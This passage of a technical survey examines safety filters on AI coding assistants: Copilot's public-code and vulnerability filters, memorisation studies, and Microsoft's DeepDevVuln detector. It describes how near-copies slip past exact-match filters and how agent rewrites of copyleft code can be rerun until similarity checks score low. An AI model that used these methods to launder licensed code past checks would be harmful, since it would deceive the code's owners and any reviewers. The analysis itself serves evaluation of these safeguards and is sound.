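In code, a small change like this can do more damage than in English. In one example, MemFree blocked `startActivity`, the Android command that opens a screen in an app, and the model wrote `startActivities` instead. That command also exists, but it takes a list of screens, and the model gave it only one. A filter that discards the whole suggestion at least avoids this kind of error.

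MemFree also hides where the code came from. It doesn't notify the developer when it changes something, and those changes make a later search for exact matches fail.

### The test on Copilot

Ippolito and colleagues also tested Copilot itself with its public-code filter on. In 2022 the filter blocked the exact text of the "fast inverse square root", a famous function from the source code of the video game *Quake*, but let through lightly altered versions. Near copies also got past the filter when Copilot was simply continuing widely duplicated text. GitHub said at the time that the filter would catch "near matches".

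The function is a fair test of the filter's purpose, since the *Quake* code is under the GPL. *Applying the Chinese Wall Reverse Engineering Technique to Large Language Model Code Editing* (2025) uses the same code to illustrate how a developer might unknowingly break a licence. But the Copilot tests covered only a handful of examples, so they show that near copies could get through the filter, but not how often they did. Ippolito and colleagues sent the paper to GitHub and OpenAI before publishing it, and GitHub may have changed the filter since.

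### How often newer models produce near copies

Two later experiments give rates for newer models. In *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code Generated by ChatGPT*, Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025) took about 7,000 Java methods (named blocks of code) from popular copyleft projects, meaning projects under the GPL or a licence with similar conditions. They asked GPT-4 to write each method five times from its opening line and description. They then compared the results with the original using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that ignores names and layout, and treated scores above 0.7 on its scale of 0 to 1 as suspicious.

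On average over the five attempts, 1.5% of the methods scored above 0.7. The share was 3.4% when only the most similar attempt at each method was counted. When GPT-4 also received the rest of the class, the larger unit of code that contains the method, these shares rose to 9.7% and 19.5%.

The higher figures probably overstate the risk for Copilot. Although a completion model always receives the surrounding code, few developers have most of someone else's copyleft class open in the editor unless they are working on that project, where its licence already applies. Colombo and colleagues worried more about a gradual build-up, in which accepting one copied method makes the next more likely. In a follow-up test, even the class's simplest methods, which only read or set a value, roughly doubled the rate of suspicious results.

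The experiment does not separate memory from coincidence, since the missing method may be easy to guess with the whole class in view.

*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by comparing versions of each model from before and after it trained on a set of code. It counted a function as memorised only if the later version reproduced it and the earlier one did not. At the same BLEU threshold of 0.75, the four models had memorised between 0.3% and 1.0% of the functions nearly word for word.

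Meeus and colleagues also looked for copies that text comparison would miss. An AI agent ran the original function and the model's version on up to ten different inputs and compared what they did. The researchers called it functional memorisation when the two behaved alike at least 80% of the time but scored below 0.75 on text comparison. It affected between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions, depending on the model and programming language. In OLMo-3-32B, the largest model, text comparison missed 92% of the functions flagged by running the code. Conversely, 67% of the functions that text comparison flagged did not behave like the original, often because they shared only comments or boilerplate.

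The rates apply only to functions that another model had picked out as containing meaningful logic. The later version of each model had also been trained on plenty of other new code, so some of what looks like memorisation may be better programming ability.

### Whether a near copy does any harm

Ippolito and colleagues put privacy in their title, but counted all memorised text alike, whether a phone number or a famous speech. Whether a near copy harms someone's privacy depends on which part changes. A copy that renames the variables around a home address still reveals the address. In one of the MemFree examples, the filter blocked the start of a web link and the model wrote an email address instead. The *Quake* function, by contrast, contains nothing private, and millions of people could already read it.

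Copyright fits the *Quake* example better. Judge Tigar's identical-copy rule in *Doe v. GitHub* does not apply to ordinary infringement claims, which can succeed if two works are substantially similar. Renaming the variables in a long and distinctive piece of code would therefore be a weak defence.

But similarity alone does not prove infringement either. *A Low Similarity Score Does Not Show Independence after Source-Conditioned Repository Rewriting* (Moumoula, Nikiema and colleagues, 2026) describes the test from *Computer Associates v. Altai*, an American case about rewritten software. The court compared the two programs only after setting aside anything dictated by efficiency or by outside constraints. This step may leave little to compare in a textbook sorting routine, and it leaves nothing in a list of consecutive numbers.

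Copyright protects the way someone wrote a program and not what the program does, so functional memorisation may not infringe copyright if the model completely restructures the function. Meeus and colleagues argue that any leak of the functions they selected would violate someone's intellectual property, which seems too strong given that they took the functions from public datasets. Functional memorisation matters more for models that learn from confidential code, such as a bank's trading rules, because the owner wants to protect the logic itself.

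So exact matching misses some copies that could matter in court and many that probably would not, and a filter that only compares text cannot distinguish between the two.

### What looser matching would cost

Some of the false alarms come from the Bloom filter itself. A 100-token output contains 91 overlapping 10-grams, so at a false-positive rate of 1% there is about a 60% chance that at least one triggers a false alarm. In MemFree a false alarm blocks a single token, but a filter that rejects whole outputs would discard the entire suggestion. Reducing the false-positive rate takes little extra memory, since by the formula above each tenfold cut adds only about 4.8 bits per n-gram.

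More memory does not stop the filter from blocking common phrases that are in the training data. Ippolito and colleagues checked the reference answers for a set of standard language tasks against their filter. Among summaries of US bills, 89% contained at least one blocked 10-gram, often the name of a law such as the Congressional Budget and Impoundment Control Act of 1974. The filter would force a model to misname the law in such a summary. Code also contains many fixed names and formats of this kind.

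Looser matching makes the second problem worse. Researchers divide copied code into four types, which Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026) set out in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*:

- exact copies, apart from comments and layout
- copies with different names or values
- copies with some statements added, removed or changed
- different code that does the same thing

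A filter that ignores names would catch the altered shopping-cart loop, except for its extra brackets. But without names, that loop is the same as any other loop that adds up a list of values, and GitHub must have many of those.

Gurioli and colleagues built a search tool for exact and renamed copies. They left out the other two types because such code may have no single identifiable source. Their tool first uses a neural network to pick the 100 most similar snippets from a collection, then ranks those by the short stretches of text they share with the query. In a test with 100,000 snippets and partly renamed queries, it matched or slightly beat a standard plagiarism detector for queries of 30 tokens or more, and it should slow down far less as the collection grows. The test measured how high the tool ranked the true source, but not how often it would wrongly flag original code as copied.

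Running the code to check whether a function behaved like the original took two to five minutes, so Meeus and colleagues looked for a faster substitute and measured its false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, text comparison found between 26% and 29% of the functions that behaved like the original, while the best language model they tried as a judge found 68%. Only about 2% of the functions in this test behaved like the original, so out of 10,000 functions the judge would correctly flag about 134 and wrongly flag about 98, a precision of 58%. Some of the 134 would also behave like the original only by coincidence.

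Since about 1% of Copilot's suggestions match public code, a looser filter that wrongly flagged another 1% would roughly double the number it blocks.

A false alarm does less harm if the tool only labels the suggestion. *CodeGenLink* (2025) presents such a tool, which collects web links for a piece of generated code, discards those whose code is not similar enough, and reports the licences of the rest. A developer can dismiss a wrong link in a few seconds, and the check can run after the suggestion has appeared.

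Any looser filter also needs a cut-off. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) treats a passage as training data if it lies within a distance ε of some passage in the training set. This definition is more precise than "near match", but someone still has to choose ε.

A licence dispute from March 2026 shows how hard the choice can be. The maintainer of chardet, a Python library that detects the character encoding of text files, used an AI coding agent to rewrite it and released the result under a more permissive licence. The original author objected. The maintainer replied that JPlag had measured at most 1.29% similarity between the new version and the previous one.

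Moumoula and colleagues tested how much such a score proves. They had three coding agents rewrite six copyleft projects from scratch with access to the original code, and each agent rewrote each project three times. Of the 54 rewrites, 42 scored below 25% similarity. Chance had a large effect on the scores. Three runs of the same agent on the same project scored 48%, 2% and 39%, so someone who wanted a low score could try again. Rewrites of different projects scored up to 10.5% against each other, and 22 of the 54 scored no higher than that against their own original. A cut-off low enough to catch those 22 would therefore flag unrelated projects too. Counting the software libraries and distinctive values that a rewrite shared with the original did not help either, because programs that one of the researchers wrote independently for the same tasks shared about as many. Only the session record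 showed that the agent had worked from the original code.

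## Microsoft's vulnerability detector for unfinished code

A vulnerability filter has to recognise dangerous patterns in code that may be entirely new, often before a line is finished. It can't rely on searching an index, as a public-code filter does, because no index could cover all the insecure code that a model might write. In *Transformer-based Vulnerability Detection in Code at EditTime*, Chan, Kharkar and colleagues (2023) described DeepDevVuln, a detector that Microsoft built for this purpose. They tested it on code that developers were typing and on the output of code models.

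### Why static analysis needs finished code

One of their examples comes from a web server that looks up an account by name:

```
app.get('/:name', function(req, res, next){
  connection.query('SELECT * FROM accounts WHERE name="' + req.params.name + '"',
```

The second line builds a database command by joining fixed text with whatever the visitor put in the web address. This makes it vulnerable to SQL injection, which is CWE-89 in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public list of software weakness types. A person can already see the fault, although two parentheses and a curly bracket haven't been closed yet.

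CodeQL, GitHub's static analysis tool, works in stages. A parser turns the text into a tree that records, for example, which arguments belong to which call. The tool uses the tree to work out how data moves through the program. It then applies rules to find dangerous routes, such as one from a visitor's input to a database command with no cleaning step on the way. If the parser rejects the code because of the open brackets, the later stages cannot run.

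More tolerant parsers recover some of this. Tree-sitter keeps the finished statements and marks only the unfinished tail as an error. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used it to pass finished statements one at a time to Semgrep, a rule-based analyser. Compared with scanning the whole file, this raised recall on incomplete snippets from 39% to 54% in Python and from 9% to 24% in JavaScript. Rules can also match local code patterns that are unsafe whatever the rest of the program does, as in the detector from *Constrained Code Generation with Diffusion Language Models* (2026).

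Even after its brackets are closed, a snippet may use functions and types from files that the analyser doesn't have. When Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cut 600 functions out of complete C programs in *SymLift*, the share that compiled fell from 100% to 12%. On a set of real C functions without their surrounding projects, CodeQL missed 93% of the faults. It also missed 84% of the faults in a set of complete programs that all compiled, so missing context can explain only part of its poor recall.

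### Learning from CodeQL's alerts

Chan and colleagues trained a neural network to give CodeQL's verdicts on code that CodeQL itself cannot analyse. A GitHub service called LGTM was already running CodeQL on public repositories. They collected files with alerts from 8,815 repositories in seven languages and turned them into training examples:

1. They found complete blocks of code, such as a method or an `if` statement.
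2. If CodeQL had flagged something in a block, they cut the block in two at a random character before the fault. If it had flagged nothing, they cut the block anywhere.
3. They treated the first piece as context and the second as the code to judge, and labelled the pair with the type of vulnerability that CodeQL had found, if any.

In the account example, the cut fell inside the word `connection`, so the context ended in `con` and the code to judge began with `nection.query(`. Real completions can also arrive while the developer is in the middle of a word, but they can stop anywhere, while the second piece always ran to the end of the block.

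The resulting dataset had about 510,000 vulnerable examples and 5 million clean ones. More than 80% of the vulnerable examples were in JavaScript or Python, and only 137 were in Ruby. To keep the test fair, the researchers put each repository entirely into the training, validation or test data, and deleted training examples that matched test ones.

The network is a version of CodeBERT, an existing model of code and its documentation, with a classification layer on top. It receives the context and the new code with a separator between them. Because fewer than 10% of the examples were vulnerable, each round of training used all the vulnerable examples and a different, equally large set of clean ones. The researchers kept the model below 100 million parameters so that it could return a result in milliseconds.

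### Six versions compared

The Microsoft researchers also tried two much larger OpenAI models as detectors: code-davinci-002, the full-size Codex model, and text-davinci-003, a related model trained further on human feedback to follow instructions. They asked each model whether a snippet was vulnerable, first with no examples and then with a few. They also fine-tuned Codex on 30,000 of their training examples, a small sample that kept the cost down.

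The test set had 100 vulnerable snippets and 906 clean ones. The vulnerable snippets came from pull requests (proposed code changes) with titles about fixing a vulnerability, and the researchers checked them by hand. Forty-five contained SQL injection and 23 contained hard-coded credentials. The clean snippets were one to ten lines long and came from files in which CodeQL had found nothing. The last column below is calculated from the published precision and recall.

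| Detector | Precision | Recall | Share of clean snippets flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDevVuln | 58.87% | 63% | 4.9% |
| Codex, fine-tuned | 69.56% | 48% | 2.3% |
| Codex, no examples | 11.08% | 98% | 87% |
| Codex, eight examples | 23.91% | 95% | 33% |
| text-davinci-003, no examples | 46.99% | 78% | 9.7% |
| text-davinci-003, six examples | 49.01% | 75% | 8.6% |

Without examples, Codex flagged about 884 of the 1,006 snippets, so its 98% recall is weak evidence that it could tell vulnerable code from safe code. It tended to report a vulnerability when a snippet left out the code needed to rule one out. For example, it reported a buffer overflow in four lines of C that wrote bytes to a memory address, because the snippet did not show the program reserving that memory.

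The wording of the prompt also affected the results. Text-davinci-003 raised about as many false alarms as Codex when the researchers asked it to "identify potential security vulnerabilities", but it reached the 47% precision in the table when they asked it to "detect any security risks".

DeepDevVuln had the best F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall), at 60.9%. But text-davinci-003 with six examples scored 59.3%, and 100 vulnerable snippets are too few to show which model is better. The researchers also ran several trials with one to nine examples and reported the best result, which favours the versions with examples. DeepDevVuln's clear advantage is its small size.

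### False alarms in mostly clean code

About 10% of the snippets in this test were vulnerable, but the share is probably much lower in ordinary use. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which Copilot produced certain weaknesses in around 2% of cases. At that rate, DeepDevVuln's precision would be far lower.

DeepDevVuln caught 63 of the 100 vulnerable snippets. A precision of 58.87% means that it flagged 107 snippets in total, so 44 were false alarms, and the false-positive rate f is 44/906, or 4.9%. With a fault rate p of 2% and a recall r of 63%:

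share of displayed suggestions still faulty = (0.02 × 0.37) / (0.02 × 0.37 + 0.98 × 0.951) ≈ 0.8%

precision = pr / [pr + (1 − p)f] = (0.02 × 0.63) / (0.02 × 0.63 + 0.98 × 0.049) ≈ 21%

Out of 10,000 suggestions, 200 would be faulty. The filter would remove 126 of them, along with about 476 sound ones. The precision would be 14% or 15% for text-davinci-003 and about 2% for Codex without examples.

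Whether 21% is acceptable depends on what the tool does with flagged code. If it silently drops the code, developers lose about one sound suggestion in 20. If it shows a warning, four out of five warnings will be wrong, and developers will soon stop reading them.

### Filtering the output of four code models

Chan and colleagues then used DeepDevVuln as an output filter on a benchmark that Hammond Pearce and colleagues had built to test Copilot. Each scenario consists of a piece of code whose natural continuation could easily introduce a particular weakness, and a CodeQL query that checks for it. Chan and colleagues took the 29 Python scenarios and added 11 in JavaScript. Four models wrote 25 completions for each scenario, DeepDevVuln removed those it flagged, and CodeQL checked the rest.

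A scenario counted as vulnerable if CodeQL found the weakness in at least one completion. The count excluded scenarios for which CodeQL could analyse none of the completions.

| Code model | Vulnerable scenarios, unfiltered | Vulnerable scenarios, filtered | Published reduction in the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 71% |
| code-cushman-001, a smaller Codex | 25 of 25 | 5 of 19 | 74% |
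| code-davinci-002 | 24 of 26 | 7 of 20 | 62% |
| text-davinci-003 | 21 of 27 | 2 of 24 | 90% |

The paper's headline claim, a reduction of up to 90%, applies only to text-davinci-003. The reduction was smaller, between 62% and 74%, for the other three models, which had little training beyond predicting text and were the kind of model that most needed the filter.

Chan and colleagues suggest that text-davinci-003 wrote code more like a human developer's, and so more like the code that DeepDevVuln had trained on. A simpler possible explanation is that text-davinci-003, which had fewer vulnerable scenarios to begin with, may also have written fewer bad completions in each. A scenario stays vulnerable if the filter misses a single bad completion. If a filter catches each one with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, the chance of missing at least one is 10% with one bad completion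 and 65% with ten. The paper reports results only by scenario, so readers cannot check this explanation.

The table also suggests, as a rough comparison, that adding the filter to a lightly tuned model did more for security on this benchmark than switching to a tuned one. The share of vulnerable scenarios was 35% for the lightly tuned code-davinci-002 with a filter and 78% for the tuned text-davinci-003 without one. Adding the filter to text-davinci-003 brought its share down to 8%. But the tuning was aimed at following instructions, so the result is little evidence about aligning a model to write secure code.

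The filter left nothing that CodeQL could analyse in six scenarios for each of the two Codex models and in three for text-davinci-003. A developer in those scenarios avoids insecure suggestions but gets no help. The published reductions do not account for these scenarios, and the paper does not report how many sound completions the filter removed across the benchmark.

### Three months in VS Code

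The team also put DeepDevVuln into a VS Code extension with about 100,000 daily users. The extension sent code to the model after each keystroke. Between November 2022 and January 2023, the team collected about 6.7 million JavaScript snippets and ran CodeQL's security queries on them for comparison. CodeQL flagged about 1,284 snippets, or one in 5,200.

Partly in response to early users' reactions, the researchers set DeepDevVuln's threshold so that it flagged about 1% of all snippets. At that setting, it caught as many as 90% of the snippets that CodeQL had flagged. They report that it reduced the rate of vulnerabilities in developers' JavaScript by 89.64%, although in their introduction they give the figure for the deployed detector as 80%.

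The 89.64% and the 90% recall are so close that they are probably the same measurement, the share of CodeQL's detections that DeepDevVuln also flagged. The paper doesn't report how many vulnerabilities developers fixed after a warning, and it leaves for later work whether fewer turned up when developers built their programs.

One per cent of 6.7 million is 67,000 snippets, and CodeQL had also flagged at most about 1,150 of them. The other 66,000 or so may be real faults that CodeQL could not detect in fragments, or they may be false alarms. The detector's precision in live use could therefore be anywhere between 2% and 100%.

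Nor does the 90% cover the faults that matter most. More than 58% of CodeQL's detections came from just two kinds of weakness, which its rules can recognise with little context. DeepDevVuln's detections were mostly of five other kinds:

- SQL injection
- code injection, where the program runs a visitor's input as code
- unsafe redirects in the browser
- unsafe redirects on the server
- weak protection of stored passwords

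CodeQL found these in fewer than one snippet in a million, so there were almost none against which to measure DeepDevVuln's recall.

### Training and testing on CodeQL

CodeQL provided the training labels, the evaluation of the filtered completions and the reference standard in live use. In all three, code with a weakness that CodeQL has no rule for counted as clean. Even in the test on pull requests, the clean snippets came from files in which CodeQL had found no problems. A detector that missed every weakness that CodeQL misses could still score very well.

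DeepDevVuln's recall was 63% on the 100 vulnerable snippets that the researchers examined by hand, which are the best check on this. They also trained it further on ReVeal, a collection of complete functions from Chromium and Debian with labels based on real bug reports. It then reached 41% precision and 61% recall, better overall than the three other methods they compared. Recall of a little over 60% on faults confirmed by people is a more believable estimate than 90% on faults found by CodeQL.

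Testing a detector on familiar faults can greatly inflate its score. Han and colleagues had an AI agent write Semgrep rules based on insecure code that models had produced for a set of programming tasks. When the agent saw code from only half of the tasks, its rules caught 97% of the faults in that half and 7% of those in the other half. DeepDevVuln learned from thousands of repositories, so it should do much better on unfamiliar code, but the scores based on CodeQL don't measure how much better.

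A partly overlapping team at Microsoft later tried the method on real projects in *Closing the Gap* (Steenhoek, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2024). They trained CodeBERT on 1.3 million CodeQL alerts and had GPT-4 check each of the model's alerts before the developer saw it. On a benchmark of Python vulnerabilities, the tool had 80% precision and 32% recall. That precision was just high enough for most developers, who tolerate up to 20% false alarms according to an earlier study.

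Seventeen Microsoft developers then ran the tool on their own code. They found 18% of the 51 alerts they discussed useful. In 31%, the tool had flagged a harmless pattern as a fault, such as ordinary text as a password. The remaining 51% lacked context. In one case, the tool warned that an attacker could redirect users to a malicious site, but the address came from an internal database that outsiders could not change.

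Steenhoek and colleagues attribute the gap between 80% and 18% to missing context and to languages that were rare in the training data. A lower fault rate probably contributed too, since working projects contain far fewer vulnerabilities than a benchmark built from them, and precision falls with the fault rate. "Useful" is also a stricter standard than "correct". Still, the tool was checking existing files, where it could read the whole function. A filter on completions has less code to read, and when it wrongly flags a suggestion, it removes it before any developer can disagree.

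### Newer detectors

Researchers have since built detectors specifically for partial code. Yu, Mangal and colleagues (2026), in *SecCodePRM*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters that splits code into steps at blank lines and scores each step as it arrives. The score rᵢ is the probability that step i is safe minus the probability that it is vulnerable, so it runs from −1 to 1. The score for the code so far is a weighted average:

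R = Σ wᵢrᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(−rᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/τ)

Steps with low scores get much larger weights, and a smaller τ increases the difference. Suppose nine steps score 0.9 and one scores −0.8. The plain average is 0.73, which would hide the problem, but with τ = 0.5 the weighted score is −0.41.

Many of the training labels came from comparing vulnerable functions with their repaired versions and marking the steps the repair changed. This makes the model less dependent on a static analyser's rules. On partial code from one benchmark, it found 56% of the vulnerable steps with 45% precision. The best general language model in the comparison had about 17 times as many parameters. Its precision was 71%, but it found only 16% of the vulnerable steps. These figures are based on steps, so they are not directly comparable with DeepDevVuln's, but both detectors miss roughly four faults in ten.

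Speed remains a problem for the more thorough methods. The tool in *SymLift* uses a language model to reconstruct how data moves through a C function, then applies fixed rules to the result. It found 86% of the faults in the real functions where CodeQL had missed nearly all of them, with 98% precision, but took almost a minute per function. A retrained CodeBERT found 17% of the same faults.

*REVA* (Lbath and Amini, 2026) cut the time to about a second, still five times Copilot's average response time for a whole completion, by reading a language model's internal activity instead of waiting for it to write an answer. The detector classified about 60% of complete C and C++ functions correctly, where guessing would get 50%, and it flagged 40% of the clean ones. If 2% of functions were vulnerable, only about 3% of its flags would be correct. Ordinary code should cause fewer false alarms, because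 the test was unusually hard: every clean function was the repaired version of a vulnerable one.

*VulnScout-C* (2026) presents a model that is fast enough, taking about 5 milliseconds per sample in batches. It had 85% precision and 86% recall on 250 samples of C code. Those results do not show how it would handle an unfinished line.

### Copilot's own filter

GitHub announced a vulnerability filter for Copilot in February 2023, just after the three months of data collection in VS Code. *GitHub Copilot Update* (Bartolo, 2023) presented it to teachers and students on February 16. According to GitHub, the filter targets the most common insecure patterns, including hard-coded credentials, SQL injection and path injection, in which user input can make a program open files it should not. When the filter finds one, Copilot blocks the suggestion and offers another. GitHub also asked users to report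 any vulnerable suggestions the filter missed.

No source shows that DeepDevVuln is the model behind GitHub's filter, although several facts suggest that it might be. Both approximate static analysis on unfinished code, Microsoft owns GitHub, the dates fit, and the three patterns that GitHub named account for 75 of the 100 vulnerable snippets in the test on pull requests. But Chan and colleagues do not name their extension, and GitHub has not named its model. DeepDevVuln's precision and recall therefore cannot be taken as the filter's, which GitHub has not published.

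GitHub's application card for inline suggestions lists "code vulnerability" among the risks that GitHub evaluates with its safety components turned on. When the underlying model changes, testers try to make it produce insecure code and compare the results with the current version's. GitHub does not publish the results, so the public evidence on whether Copilot became safer comes from outsiders who tested its suggestions before and after GitHub added the filter.

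## Copilot's security before and after its vulnerability filter

One research group tested Copilot in 2021, and another gave it nearly the same coding tasks in 2023, after GitHub had added the vulnerability filter. Between the two tests, the share of vulnerable Python suggestions fell from more than a third to 27%. The filter may explain some of that fall, but GitHub had also changed the model, and the second group measured several weaknesses differently.

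### The 2021 test

For *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues tested the preview version of Copilot in August 2021. They wrote 89 scenarios, each inviting a particular weakness, including the 29 in Python that Chan and colleagues later used to test DeepDevVuln. In one scenario, Copilot had to write a web page that removes a visitor's email address from a mailing list, where a quick but insecure solution is to paste the address straight into a database command.

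"Asleep at the Keyboard?" tested Copilot by requesting 25 completions per scenario, discarding duplicates and code that would not compile, and checking the rest for one weakness per scenario. The checks used CodeQL where possible and manual review otherwise. About 40% of the 1,689 remaining programs were vulnerable.

The researchers picked situations in which mistakes are likely, so the result does not mean that 40% of Copilot's code was insecure. But they scored leniently. A suggestion passed if it built a dangerous database command without running it, if it relied on an undefined function that might have been unsafe, or if its only weakness was one that the scenario wasn't testing.

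Pearce and colleagues did not ask programmers to attempt the same tasks. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) summarises another study that comes closer to comparing Copilot with people. In that study, researchers put Copilot in situations where programmers had introduced known vulnerabilities into C and C++ projects. Copilot repeated the vulnerability about 33% of the time and wrote the later fix 25% of the time. The comparison favours Copilot because it includes only cases that the programmers got wrong.

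The code around the gap made a large difference to the security of Copilot's completions. In a separate set of prompts, Pearce and colleagues kept one database task the same and made small changes around it.

| Change to the prompt | Vulnerable suggestions |
|---|---|
| None | 6 of 25 |
| Comment asks for code "in a secure manner" | 10 of 25 |
| Comment mentions a "fixed sql injection vulnerability" | 12 of 25 |
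| Safe database function added above the gap | 0 of 18 |
| Vulnerable database function added above the gap | 17 of 18 |

The comments about security did not help, and with so few suggestions the increases could be chance. The effect of the neighbouring function is far too large to be chance. Chen and colleagues had already seen Codex imitate code in the same way when they gave it buggy examples.

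It also limits what a filter can achieve. A filter with DeepDevVuln's error rates would cut the share of vulnerable completions from 24% to 11% on the unchanged prompt, but only from 94% to 87% when the completion came below the vulnerable function.

### The same scenarios in 2023

Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, repeated the 29 Python scenarios from the main part of the 2021 test. They reported that the share of vulnerable code had fallen from 36.54% to 27.25%, but their introduction gives the fall as 35.35% to 25.06%.

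Both 2023 figures are based on the same 112 vulnerable suggestions. Dividing by the 411 suggestions in the 2023 paper's results table gives 27.25%, and dividing by 447, a total given elsewhere in the paper, gives 25.06%. The 36.54% figure for 2021 appears to rest on a copying error. For one scenario about hard-coded credentials, Pearce and colleagues found 11 vulnerable suggestions out of 21, but the 2023 table lists 1 out of 22. Correcting this makes the 2021 rate 219 of 571, or 38.35%.

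The results for individual weaknesses allow a rough test of the filter. GitHub had named hard-coded credentials, SQL injection and path injection (which the researchers call path traversal) as three of the filter's targets. If the filter caused the improvement, the results for these three should have improved more than the rest. The table uses the corrected 2021 numbers.

| Weakness | Vulnerable in 2021 | Vulnerable in 2023 |
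|---|---|---|
| *Named by GitHub* | | |
| Hard-coded credentials | 23 of 65 (35%) | 0 of 47 (0%) |
| Path traversal | 12 of 30 (40%) | 3 of 25 (12%) |
| SQL injection | 33 of 57 (58%) | 23 of 52 (44%) |
| **All three** | **68 of 152 (45%)** | **26 of 124 (21%)** |
| *Not named by GitHub* | | |
| Weakly protected credentials | 40 of 61 (66%) | 3 of 46 (7%) |
| Exposure of sensitive information | 20 of 57 (35%) | 2 of 16 (13%) |
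| Upload of dangerous files | 32 of 63 (51%) | 12 of 36 (33%) |
| Operating-system command injection | 15 of 23 (65%) | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| Missing authentication | 16 of 55 (29%) | 21 of 44 (48%) |
| Unsafe deserialisation | 20 of 68 (29%) | 35 of 57 (61%) |
| Three others | 8 of 92 (9%) | 3 of 66 (5%) |
| **All nine** | **151 of 419 (36%)** | **86 of 287 (30%)** |

Copilot improved more on the named weaknesses, by 24 percentage points compared with 6 on the others. The first suggestion for each scenario, which is the one a developer is most likely to accept, follows the same pattern. The number of scenarios with a vulnerable first suggestion fell from four to none among the eight about named weaknesses, but only from seven to five among the other 21.

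Copilot's results for unsafe deserialisation became clearly worse. In these scenarios, a web application receives data in YAML, a text format for structured data, and must convert it into Python objects. Copilot often used the general-purpose `yaml.load` function, which can let an attacker run code by sending a specially written file. The share of vulnerable suggestions rose in all three scenarios, from 26% to 77% in one of them. GitHub had not named this weakness as a target of the filter.

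The division between weaknesses GitHub named and those it didn't is only approximate, because GitHub gave its three patterns as examples. The filter may also have covered other weaknesses, such as weakly protected credentials, which were among the faults DeepDevVuln flagged most often in VS Code.

### What else changed between the tests

Copilot's model changed between the two tests. Pearce and colleagues tested a preview in 2021 that was based on an early Codex model. GitHub moved Copilot to fill-in-the-middle in early 2023, at about the time it added the filter. The improvement in database code in the table could therefore come from the model writing safer code or from the filter blocking unsafe code.

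The method of detecting weaknesses had changed too. Pearce and colleagues had written their own CodeQL queries for hard-coded credentials and for one path traversal scenario, in which Copilot has to unpack an archive that may contain malicious file names. Those queries no longer worked with the 2023 version of CodeQL, so Majdinasab and colleagues used others. Across the four scenarios that these queries covered, vulnerable suggestions fell from 30 of 72 to 0 of 53. Majdinasab and colleagues acknowledge that the new CodeQL version is part of the reason for the fall in hard-coded credentials.

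The two groups applied different standards to weakly protected credentials. A website should store passwords only after passing them through a hash function, which scrambles them so that they are hard to recover. Pearce and colleagues marked a suggestion as vulnerable if it used an outdated function such as MD5, which Copilot's suggestions frequently did. Majdinasab and colleagues decided not to consider the strength of the function. In one of the three scenarios, most of the 2023 suggestions also contained errors, and the researchers marked those as not vulnerable. The fall from 40 vulnerable suggestions to 3 is therefore poor evidence that Copilot had become better at protecting passwords.

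The overall improvement disappears without the seven scenarios that had a different query or standard. In the other 22 scenarios, 149 of 438 suggestions (34%) were vulnerable in 2021, and 109 of 312 (35%) were in 2023.

That comparison is also flawed, because it gives more weight to scenarios with more suggestions. For missing authentication, the vulnerable share rose from 29% to 48%, but one difficult scenario supplied 32 of the 44 suggestions in 2023, against 10 of the 55 in 2021. If each of the three scenarios counts equally, the share is 31% in both years. If all 22 scenarios count equally, the overall share falls from 36% to 27%. Whether Copilot improved at all on these scenarios therefore depends on the weighting.

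The numbers of suggestions differ so much partly because the two groups removed duplicates differently. Pearce and colleagues treated two suggestions as different if a variable name differed. Majdinasab and colleagues compared the structure of the code and ignored names, which left fewer suggestions. They collected up to 55 suggestions for each scenario, but one scenario ended up with only one usable suggestion. They also discarded code with syntax errors, whereas Pearce and colleagues automatically repaired simple errors, such as a missing bracket.

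Removing duplicates can make the measured rate of vulnerable code very different from the rate a developer would see. Suppose Copilot writes the same safe solution 50 times and five different vulnerable ones once each. A developer would see vulnerable code 9% of the time. Removing the duplicates leaves one safe solution and five vulnerable ones, a rate of 83%.

Some of the hand labels are also open to question. Majdinasab and colleagues present one suggestion as an example of missing authentication, in a scenario where a user changes an account's email address. The code looks up the username together with the password the user has just entered, and changes the address only if they match. That is a form of authentication, even if the code handles the password badly in other ways.

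A clean test would run the same model on the same prompts with the filter on and off, and count every suggestion before removing duplicates. Chan and colleagues could do something close to this with DeepDevVuln because they controlled both the models' output and the detector. Outsiders can't do it with Copilot, because GitHub lets customers turn off the public-code filter but describes no such setting for the vulnerability filter. The filter also may not have checked every suggestion in the 2023 test, since the researchers collected lists of alternative solutions and did not establish that Copilot filters these in the same way as ghost text.

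### The SQL scenario that got worse

In one of the SQL scenarios, the share of vulnerable suggestions rose after GitHub added a filter against SQL injection, from 12 of 25 (48%) in the 2021 test to 19 of 27 (70%) in the 2023 test.

The program is a web page for buying shares. The prompt reads the name of the stock and the quantity from a form, opens the database and leaves Copilot to record the order. A vulnerable suggestion did it roughly like this:

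```
cursor.execute("INSERT INTO stocks_bought (...) VALUES ('{}', '{}', '{}')"
    .format(username, stock_name, stock_quantity))
```

Like the account lookup in Chan and colleagues' paper, this code puts the visitor's input straight into the database command. This is a textbook SQL injection vulnerability, and one would expect the filter to stop it. A safe version would send the command and the values separately, so that the database treats the input as data.

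If the filter was checking these suggestions, it missed at least 19 different vulnerable ones. This count is not enough to calculate the filter's recall, because nobody outside GitHub knows how many other vulnerable suggestions it blocked. It could have blocked none or many more than 19.

Unless the filter did worse than chance, however, something else must have contributed to the increase, such as the new model or the stricter removal of duplicates.

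The change could also have been due to chance. With 25 suggestions in one test and 27 in the other, its rough 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 4 percentage points to a rise of 48.

There may have been no real increase. Majdinasab and colleagues number the share-buying scenario 89-1, but Pearce and colleagues used 89-1 for a function that saves a text message and 89-2 for the share-buying page. If the 2023 table swaps the two, the share-buying page started at 13 of 20, or 65%, and the rise to 70% would be trivial. The message function would have gone from 48% to 44%, which is also no real change.

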